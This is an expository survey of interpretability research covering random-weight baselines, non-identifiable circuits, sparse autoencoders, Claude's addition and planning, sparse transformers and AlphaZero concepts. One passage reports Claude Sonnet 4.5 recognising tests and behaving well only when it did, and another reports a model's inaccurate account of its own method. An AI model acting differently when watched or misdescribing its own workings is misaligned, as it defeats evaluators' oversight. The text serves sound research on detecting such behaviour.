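In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional scenes, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of noise will give about 50 positive results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several influential interpretability methods, including probes and circuit discovery, that have given plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

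Sparse autoencoders are on the list because of an experiment on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared the trained models with three randomized versions. The first replaced every table of weights with random noise that had the same average and spread. The second did the same but kept the original numbers that represent each word at the input and output. The third was the model before training.

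They fitted autoencoders to each version and picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, described each feature. The score measured how well the model could use the description to tell whether marked words activated the feature.

The scores for the trained and scrambled versions overlapped in the largest Pythia model and differed more in the smallest. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, the scores fell almost to chance, so the scores could still be used to detect a complete absence of structure.

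The features themselves suggest an explanation, since some respond to single words and such features are usually easy to describe. One feature from a scrambled model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Others responded to "small" or "tasks". An autoencoder can find features like these even if the model has learned nothing, because a given word always enters the model as the same numbers and random layers keep different words fairly distinct.

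Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. If a share *p*ᵢ of the activity falls on word *i*, the spread is

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

which is 0 for a feature that responds to one word and 2 for a feature that responds equally to four. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, but in the scrambled ones it stayed low. Some features of the trained model responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. The autoencoders had found something in the trained models that was missing from the random ones, but the usual score did not show it.

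### A hundred random copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. A researcher runs the same analysis on the trained network and on *B* copies with random weights. If *r* of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

*p* = (1 + *r*)/(*B* + 1).

With 100 copies, none of which matches the trained network, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05.

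The paper applies the test to probes on the language model BERT. One probe had to distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones. At every layer, it did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

A further experiment tested how well the latitude and longitude of places could be predicted from the activations of a small Pythia model. The numbers representing the input words already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

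BERT may still contain information about whether a review is positive, despite these results. A review containing the word "awful" is easy to classify from its words alone, and random layers pass much of that information on, so a probe's success is poor evidence that BERT learned to work out the reviewer's opinion. The right comparison depends on the claim. To find out what one layer contributes, for example, a researcher can randomise only that layer.

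### Two routes to the same answer

A result can pass this test and still support several explanations. The same paper gives the example of a very small network that receives a single bit *X*, copies it to two units, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The output therefore always equals *X*.

Suppose that a researcher looks for the circuit by setting units to zero, and the output stays correct when only *A* or only *B* is zeroed. The researcher could conclude that *A* produces the output, that *B* does, or that both do. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out the correct answer, that both units matter, and gives no reason to choose between the other two.

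The researcher can settle the question with another experiment, setting *A* to 1 while *X* is 0. The network outputs 1. If only *B* mattered, the output would have been 0. Setting *B* to 1 likewise refutes the idea that only *A* matters.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence, under stated assumptions, allows only one value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that most common interpretability questions are not identifiable, and that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates. They should state which questions an explanation is meant to answer, what form it may take and how they measure its errors. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them, much as a statistician reports a range instead of a single number. Testing the explanations on more questions can only shrink this set, provided that at least one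 explanation answers them all correctly. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated how many explanations can fit the same network by studying networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inner layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. They tried the two usual strategies, starting from the network and starting from a candidate algorithm.

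Researchers tested every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they worked layer by layer, listing every logic gate that could account for a neuron's activations, given the gates already assigned to the neurons feeding into it. They did not count swapping the labels 0 and 1 as a new interpretation. The circuits had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

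Different algorithms can also compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. When both inputs are 1, both checks succeed in the first algorithm and fail in the second, so the algorithms have different intermediate values.

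Méloux and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values of two candidate algorithms. They tested each match by swapping in values from another input, as in activation patching, and checking whether the network's output changed in the same way as the algorithm's. They found 159 matches that always passed, including some for each algorithm.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the inner layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

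The first strategy's totals exaggerate the disagreement. It counts two circuits as different even if one merely has an extra connection, and it runs each circuit on its own, the kind of test that could not separate *A* from *B*. But the second strategy used a stronger test and still failed to single out one algorithm. A better reason for caution is that XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the slight noise that the researchers added, so it allows fewer experiments that could tell explanations apart than more varied tasks do.

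### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two studies from 2026 looked for the same problem in language models and came to different conclusions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines how five Pythia models copy. Given a sequence of unrelated words with the pattern A B C D … A B C, a model should continue with D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture of all four. For each model and each set of words, they ran the circuit-finding method ACDC three times with fresh samples, which gave 75 circuits.

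In the largest model, with 1.4 billion weights, two circuits from the same band shared on average only 38% of their combined connections. Yet circuits did about as well on each other's test sequences as on their own. Adding connections found only in one band's circuits improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on that band. The researchers also replaced a model's activations at the last word with activations from a different band. In all but the smallest model, the answer followed the replacement at least 94% of the time.

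Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that each run of ACDC picks out a different part of one mechanism with many redundant connections. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to recall a memorised answer when given another. The tests found two mechanisms in these models.

The copying circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger and containing most of the connections in the circuits for more common words.

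The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same explanation. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as one in which John gives Mary a drink. The study varied seven choices an analyst must make, including how to disable a connection and how to score a circuit, and took every option from published work.

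Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed set of rules turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers did most of the computation and how widely it was spread. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the computation happened mainly in the early layers, and the next most common was that it happened mainly in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections.

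Much of this disagreement arose because the circuits ranged in size from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The methods therefore found some real structure, but not reliably enough for Mahale's purpose.

Mahale also tested whether the circuits behaved alike. On average, a pair of circuits agreed about 60.3% of the examples, in the sense that both got an example right or both got it wrong. But some agreement is inevitable. Two circuits that are each right on a random 70% of examples will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

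κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015 and concluded that the circuits were not versions of one mechanism.

This goes further than the evidence supports. The largest circuits were about 95% accurate and agreed on about 92% of examples, so their low kappa means only that they made their few mistakes on different examples. Two incomplete descriptions of the same mechanism could also make different mistakes. The result does show that one circuit can't simply replace another as an explanation of a particular answer.

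Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept the method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. Circuits found by disabling connections in different ways may differ because each way tests something different about the model. Mahale's study covers one small model and one task, and Bayat Makou and colleagues' study deals mainly with copying, so neither shows which pattern is more common.

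### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Scientists often accept several descriptions of the same thing. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe a system in different terms but predict the same motion. Similarly, two accounts of a network may describe it at different levels, or turn out to be aspects of one structure, as the matrices and cosets did in the permutation networks.

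This doesn't resolve the problem raised by the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues compared only explanations with the same aim and level of detail. The two algorithms have different intermediate values, so both could be correct only if the network contained both, just as the network with *A* and *B* contains two routes.

Stricter criteria might rule out some candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit was not enough, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts outside the circuit. Compact proofs impose a similar requirement, because anything left unexplained weakens the guarantee.

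One could also drop the requirement that an explanation be unique and ask only that it help predict or control a network. This is reasonable, but whether an explanation helps depends on the use. Someone who believed that only *A* mattered would predict every normal output correctly, but if they tried to switch the network off by removing *A*, nothing would happen.

### Predicting what would change the answer

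Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested usefulness by asking whether an explanation helps somebody predict how a model's behaviour will change when its input changes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min.

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. So randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed "max" and "min" as "a" and "b". It apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

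The researchers automated the search for such cases. They collected 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most from real conversations with chatbots. An AI agent picked out unexpected behaviour, edited the prompt and ran the model again. If an edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, the researchers labelled the claim that the edit mattered as true. If the change was 15 points or less, they labelled the claim as false. These labels can be used to check explanations without anyone knowing how the model works.

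The predictor was another language model, Claude Opus 4.8. It read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to matter. Karvonen and colleagues then let it use tools that read Gemma's activations, with up to five requests per claim. The table gives the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one.

| What Opus 4.8 could use | Score on 1,294 claims about Gemma |
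|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 81.4% |
| With sparse autoencoders | 81.2% |
| With activation oracles | 81.0% |
| With natural language autoencoders | 80.8% |

None of the tools helped. Two other predictors, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gained nothing either, and natural language autoencoders reduced Gemini's score from 79.3% to 65.4%.

The tools' output usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues checked the output of the natural language autoencoders on 479 true claims and found an explicit statement that one caused the other in only three.

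Sometimes the output was misleading. A user asked Gemma about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. But the descriptions of its activations mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

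Similar tools have done better at finding behaviours that researchers planted. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour is easier to spot because it often shows up in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt. In their own study, the causes were already in the prompt, and it was hard to tell which part of the prompt mattered.

Defenders of these tools often recommend them for suggesting hypotheses rather than testing hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues therefore returned to published successes, including the discovery that badly translated training data had led Claude to answer English prompts in Russian. They described the behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models trained before the discovery was published. Opus 4.1 named the cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. At least in this case, the hypothesis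 could be reached without the tool.

Models trained to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour improved a great deal and came close to Opus 4.8. But when two small models were each trained on the same data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. A model therefore had no detectable advantage in predicting itself over an outsider with the same evidence.

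The study's predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. This ruled out activation patching, which provides some of the best evidence about mechanisms. The explanations also covered only behaviour. For example, knowing that the names "max" and "min" mislead Gemma doesn't reveal which circuit is responsible.

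Anyone who can run a model can settle claims like these by editing the prompt. Explanations matter most when researchers can't run such an experiment, for example when they want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The tools' failure on the easier questions is only indirect evidence about these harder ones, but it is a reason to trust the tools less on them.

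## How much has been understood in large language models and superhuman game players?

In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model it had released five months earlier. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the model arrived at particular answers. They used attribution graphs, which show how features influenced one another on a single prompt, and then tested the graphs by suppressing or swapping features in the model itself.

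One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could first have identified the state as Texas. The graph contained both a shortcut from Dallas to Austin and a path through features for Texas. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento".

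Researchers gave a model a prompt describing a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't name it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits gallbladder disease. Features for that disease had also been active before, but more weakly.

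The model planned possible rhymes for the couplet about a carrot and a rabbit before it began the second line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at that point, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the features may not capture all of its plans.

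### How Claude adds 36 and 59

People usually learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying 1 and then adding the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead uses two paths at the same time. On one path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. On the other path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

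When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. They redrew the graph for this longer conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of the method the model had described. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. If so, its explanation is better evidence of how people add than of how the model does. A system's description of itself can't simply replace the designer's missing description.

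The addition-table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no obvious connection to arithmetic. In one case the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Its first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the end time of a period of about 39 minutes that began at 6 minutes past the hour.

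Probably no one would think to look for addition in a bibliography. Lindsey and colleagues use cases like these to argue for methods that do not start from a list of hypotheses, because testing a guess is often easier than making the right one. Still, they recognised what the feature was doing in the reference only because they knew how journals number their volumes.

### A quarter of the prompts

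Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they say that even in these cases they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The examples show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how the model usually works.

The researchers also have to simplify the graphs to make them readable. When the model works out a sum whose answer is 95, many of the active features only indicate that the text is about numbers, or make the model more likely to write some number. The model needs these features to answer, but they don't explain why the answer is 95. The researchers leave most of them out, along with much else. They report that almost every prompt they looked at involved several mechanisms working in parallel.

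Some of the tests that Lindsey and colleagues ran on the model are also stronger evidence than others. When researchers change a feature, some of the effects on other features follow automatically from the method, so the fact that those effects match the graph is weak evidence. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final answer, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento. They also chose their labels and groupings before running the tests, which makes it less likely that they fitted the explanation to the results.

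The explanation of how Claude does addition partly meets the standard of a short, faithful summary. It is short, and it correctly predicts how the year in the journal reference changes when researchers swap one entry of the addition table for another. But it is a simplification, and no comparable explanation exists for the model as a whole. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss something important if someone used it to check a model for dangerous reasoning.

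### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can also make a network easier to understand by changing how they train it. The circuit that closes quotation marks comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, so the network has less opportunity to spread one concept over many neurons.

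Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched a language model for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for the quotation task needs only nine connections. Its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that the researchers think someone could have worked out the circuit without knowing the task.

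A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. In Python, a list inside another list needs two. The circuit produces a signal at each opening bracket, averages that signal over all the text so far, and closes with two brackets if the average is high enough.

Because this method relies on an average, it can mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. A nested list with two opening brackets among 10 pieces of text averages 0.2, while a flat list of the same length averages 0.1. If the nested list grows to 20 pieces with no more opening brackets, its average also falls to 0.1, and the circuit can no longer distinguish it from the short flat list. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists and found that the complete model made this mistake. They could also make it mistake a flat list for a nested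 one by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, although nobody had looked at their circuits.

This is better evidence of understanding than a plausible label for a feature, because the explanation predicted a failure the researchers had not yet seen. Karvonen and colleagues found that tools for reading activations did not help anyone make predictions of this kind. The difference may be that Gao and colleagues had a complete algorithm, whereas the tools gave users a list of concepts.

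However, Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied in detail because these looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The parts of the bracket circuit have so many other connections that the circuit would probably have been hard to find without knowing the task. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the leading models and have not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

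One possible way around this problem is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In an early test, researchers gave the models text that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's representation of the mark to a single one, and translated that change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. If the approach works on larger models, researchers could use it to study one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, without explaining everything else the model does.

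### What is one weight for?

Finding a circuit for a known task does not show what its parts do in other contexts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore asked whether a single weight has one describable use across all the text a model handles. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write rules describing those places. In a model trained on children's stories, one weight mattered mainly around words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

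To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. The share of the weight's effect that this restores is

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss).

Suppose the normal loss is 2.00, removing the weight raises it to 2.10, and keeping the weight only where the rule applies gives 2.02. The recovery is 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.8. A rule that applied everywhere would score perfectly without being informative, so the researchers also kept the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should restore very little. A rule passed if keeping the weight only where the rule applied restored at least 75% of the effect, keeping it only elsewhere restored at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

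| Model | Weights whose rule passed on the text used to write it | Weights whose rule passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia with 70 million weights | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights outside the attention operations. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, because they have the same structure. The sparse one has about six times as many weights with a reliable description. Fluent descriptions can easily mislead, as the first column shows. Twelve per cent of the weights in Pythia seemed to have a clear use until the researchers tested the descriptions on other text.

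These descriptions specify when a weight matters but not what it computes. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description of this kind. Some of them may do nothing important, since the share with reliable descriptions was higher, roughly a quarter, among the weights with the largest effects. Others may have several uses that no short rule can cover.

### Full understanding, useful understanding, or neither

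Results like these have not settled what the field should try to achieve. The most ambitious goal is to recover the whole algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of the field by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), describes this as turning learned weights into algorithms or pseudocode that people can read. Gao and colleagues share this aim, but concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability research and so has a commercial interest, is more confident. Its *on optimism for interpretability* compares the future of the field to software engineering, with researchers tracing a fault in a network to its cause and editing it out.

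The ambitious programme depends partly on different networks learning similar mechanisms. Sawant and Krejčí write that the effort to understand language models would otherwise be practically doomed, because researchers would have to start again with every network. This seems exaggerated, because general methods would still carry over, as they did between permutation networks that had learned different representations, though the work would be much slower.

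Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and did early work on modular addition, used to share the ambitious goal. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version is probably dead. In December 2025 Nanda and his colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up trying to completely reverse engineer networks. They now choose a practical problem in AI safety, find a measurable task that resembles it, and try the simplest methods first.

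Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders, which had taken years to develop, did no better.

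Nanda and colleagues conclude that very incomplete understanding can be useful. This is convincing as advice about how to spend research time, but it shifts the question from whether a model can be understood to whether partial understanding is useful. The researchers could change how the model behaved but could not describe how it recognises a test or what it does with that information. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that this kind of intervention may produce some of the bad behaviour as a side effect instead of revealing it.

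Nanda and colleagues' reasons for abandoning the larger goal bear more directly on whether networks can be understood. Sparse autoencoders still make substantial errors when they reconstruct activations, and the errors show no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Models now write long chains of reasoning and use external tools, so a single answer can depend on many steps. Methods for training readable networks are still too expensive to use on the leading models. These reasons all describe slow progress with particular methods, and Nanda and colleagues accept that more time and investment might still overcome these problems.

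The team also describes misjudging its progress. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and measured success by how accurately they could rebuild activations with few features. The scores went up, but nobody knew what accuracy would count as understanding. The team had also predicted that classifiers built on the features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. It still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

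Judging a method by its results on a task can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that works only when a model openly states that it is about to lie. The detector would do very well on a test full of such statements but miss any deception that mattered.

The announcement drew criticism from opposite directions. One reader who commented on *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance what their theories would be good for. This reader thought researchers who require a practical result within ten years will tend to miss the deepest explanations. Another, who had doubted for years that studying detailed mechanisms would succeed, thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable and that the field had given one approach too much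 prominence. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott had published a commentary that May titled *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons and clowns is the best reason to think that detailed mechanisms are the wrong target. If most of what a network stores is particular facts, a complete account of it will be about as long as the network. The way Claude adds numbers partly fits this argument, because part of the mechanism is a memorised table, and further study can't shorten a table of arbitrary facts. But the table has a clear role in a mechanism that people can describe, and Claude uses the same entries for sums, journals and astronomy. So a network can contain a good deal of memorised detail and still have an organisation worth explaining.

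In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues list the ambitious and pragmatic programmes as two of six approaches. The other four study how models develop during training, trace behaviour to its causes over time, train models to interpret themselves, and automate the research. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow. They include supporters of several of these approaches, and they consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the failures that matter most for safety.

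### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so most of their concepts are probably familiar to somebody. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, is a harder case because it learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games, and became stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations.

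Researchers looked first for concepts that people already had. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activations. AlphaZero apparently learned some of these concepts by itself, which makes it more likely that people can understand at least part of what it learned. But searching for known concepts can't find ones that no person has had.

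Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find such ideas and teach them to grandmasters. They started from positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, because a disagreement suggested that the stronger version had learned something difficult. For each position, the search produced the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and several that it rejected. The researchers assumed that some concept explained the preference, and that it corresponded to a direction *v* in the network's activations. They looked for a *v* with few nonzero entries such that, at every step *t*,

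*v* · *z*ₜ(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(rejected),

where *z*ₜ is the list of activations after *t* moves. As a small example, suppose that the activations are (2, 1) and then (3, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (1, 2) along the rejected one. The direction (1, 0) meets the condition, because 2 is greater than 1 and 3 is greater than 1. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

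The method didn't require anyone to name a concept, but it produces many directions that are useless or already familiar. The researchers first checked whether each concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating it. They trained this version on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if the early version learned more from its positions than from random ones, which removed 97.6% of the candidates.

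They then checked whether each remaining concept was new. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and compared how well each set of activations could reproduce the concept's direction. They discarded the concept if the activations from human games did as well or better, which removed a further 27.1%.

The second test measures novelty rather indirectly. It depends on which positions occur in human games, and grandmasters may know ideas they seldom get to play. Schut and colleagues chose it because novelty is also hard to judge from a description. Describing a new idea in words will make it sound like old ones.

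### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles took part. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

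| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, worse on two and the same on three.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn attack, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king position. In one continuation, this allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen, normally worth nine points, for two pieces worth six, and continue developing its position with an advantage. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens,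 but the grandmaster had not thought of combining them here. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two afterwards.

Another concept involved giving up material to gain space on the board. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, but afterwards rejected the right move in a new one because it seemed to let the opponent keep an extra pawn. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that strong players have firm habits of judging what matters in a position, such as getting the king to safety early, and that AlphaZero lacks these habits. It also reports that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose something else.

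The study had only four players, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept, but they seem to overstate the result's precision. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. A player can gain or lose only whole puzzles, so a mix of eight gains, two losses and three ties with that average has a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be chance, but it is much less certain than reported.

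The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may have just reminded the grandmasters to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players of this strength look for such moves anyway. When they taught the early version of AlphaZero, they dealt with a similar problem by training it on random positions as a comparison. No grandmasters studied random positions, so the trial can't separate learning a particular concept from learning to think more like AlphaZero in general. The final puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since the researchers divided them at random and each player saw only a few.

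### Do people recognise only what they already know?

The grandmasters improved after learning a concept that was new to them, which suggests that people can recognise concepts they don't already have. The trial was small, so this is only moderate evidence. The study of Claude is stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise but found that it planned, and nobody would have proposed its method of addition from knowing how people add.

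They still relied heavily on what they already knew. Claude adds using a table of single digits and a rough estimate, and a schoolchild could understand both. The grandmasters could follow AlphaZero's plan because they knew what a weakened king looks like. An interpreter apparently needs enough familiar concepts to describe the parts of a new one, but doesn't need to know the new one beforehand. A player may not even need a description, since the grandmasters learned from examples alone. Schut and colleagues admit that their own explanations of the concepts may not capture them fully.

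None of this knowledge had to come from AlphaZero's makers. They did not know its chess concepts, and the people best able to learn them were grandmasters. But the researchers did need the makers' saved copies of AlphaZero from different stages of its training, both to choose the positions and to have a student network to teach.

Both studies were likely to find things that people can understand. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another player could learn, so their results do not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human players. Lindsey and colleagues published the cases in which they could make sense of the graph. They attribute many of their failures to known limits of their tools, such as the inability to explain attention. But if Claude sometimes used a method with no familiar parts, that would also produce a graph that nobody could label, and they would count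 the prompt as another one without a satisfying explanation.

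## Are some networks impossible to understand from their weights alone?

Researchers may fail to understand a network because no short explanation of it exists, because finding one would take too much computing, or because the network's maker has one that nobody else can recover. An interpreter would need the maker's knowledge only in the last case. People who call networks inscrutable often don't say which case they mean, and the evidence for each is quite different.

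### Systems without a shortcut

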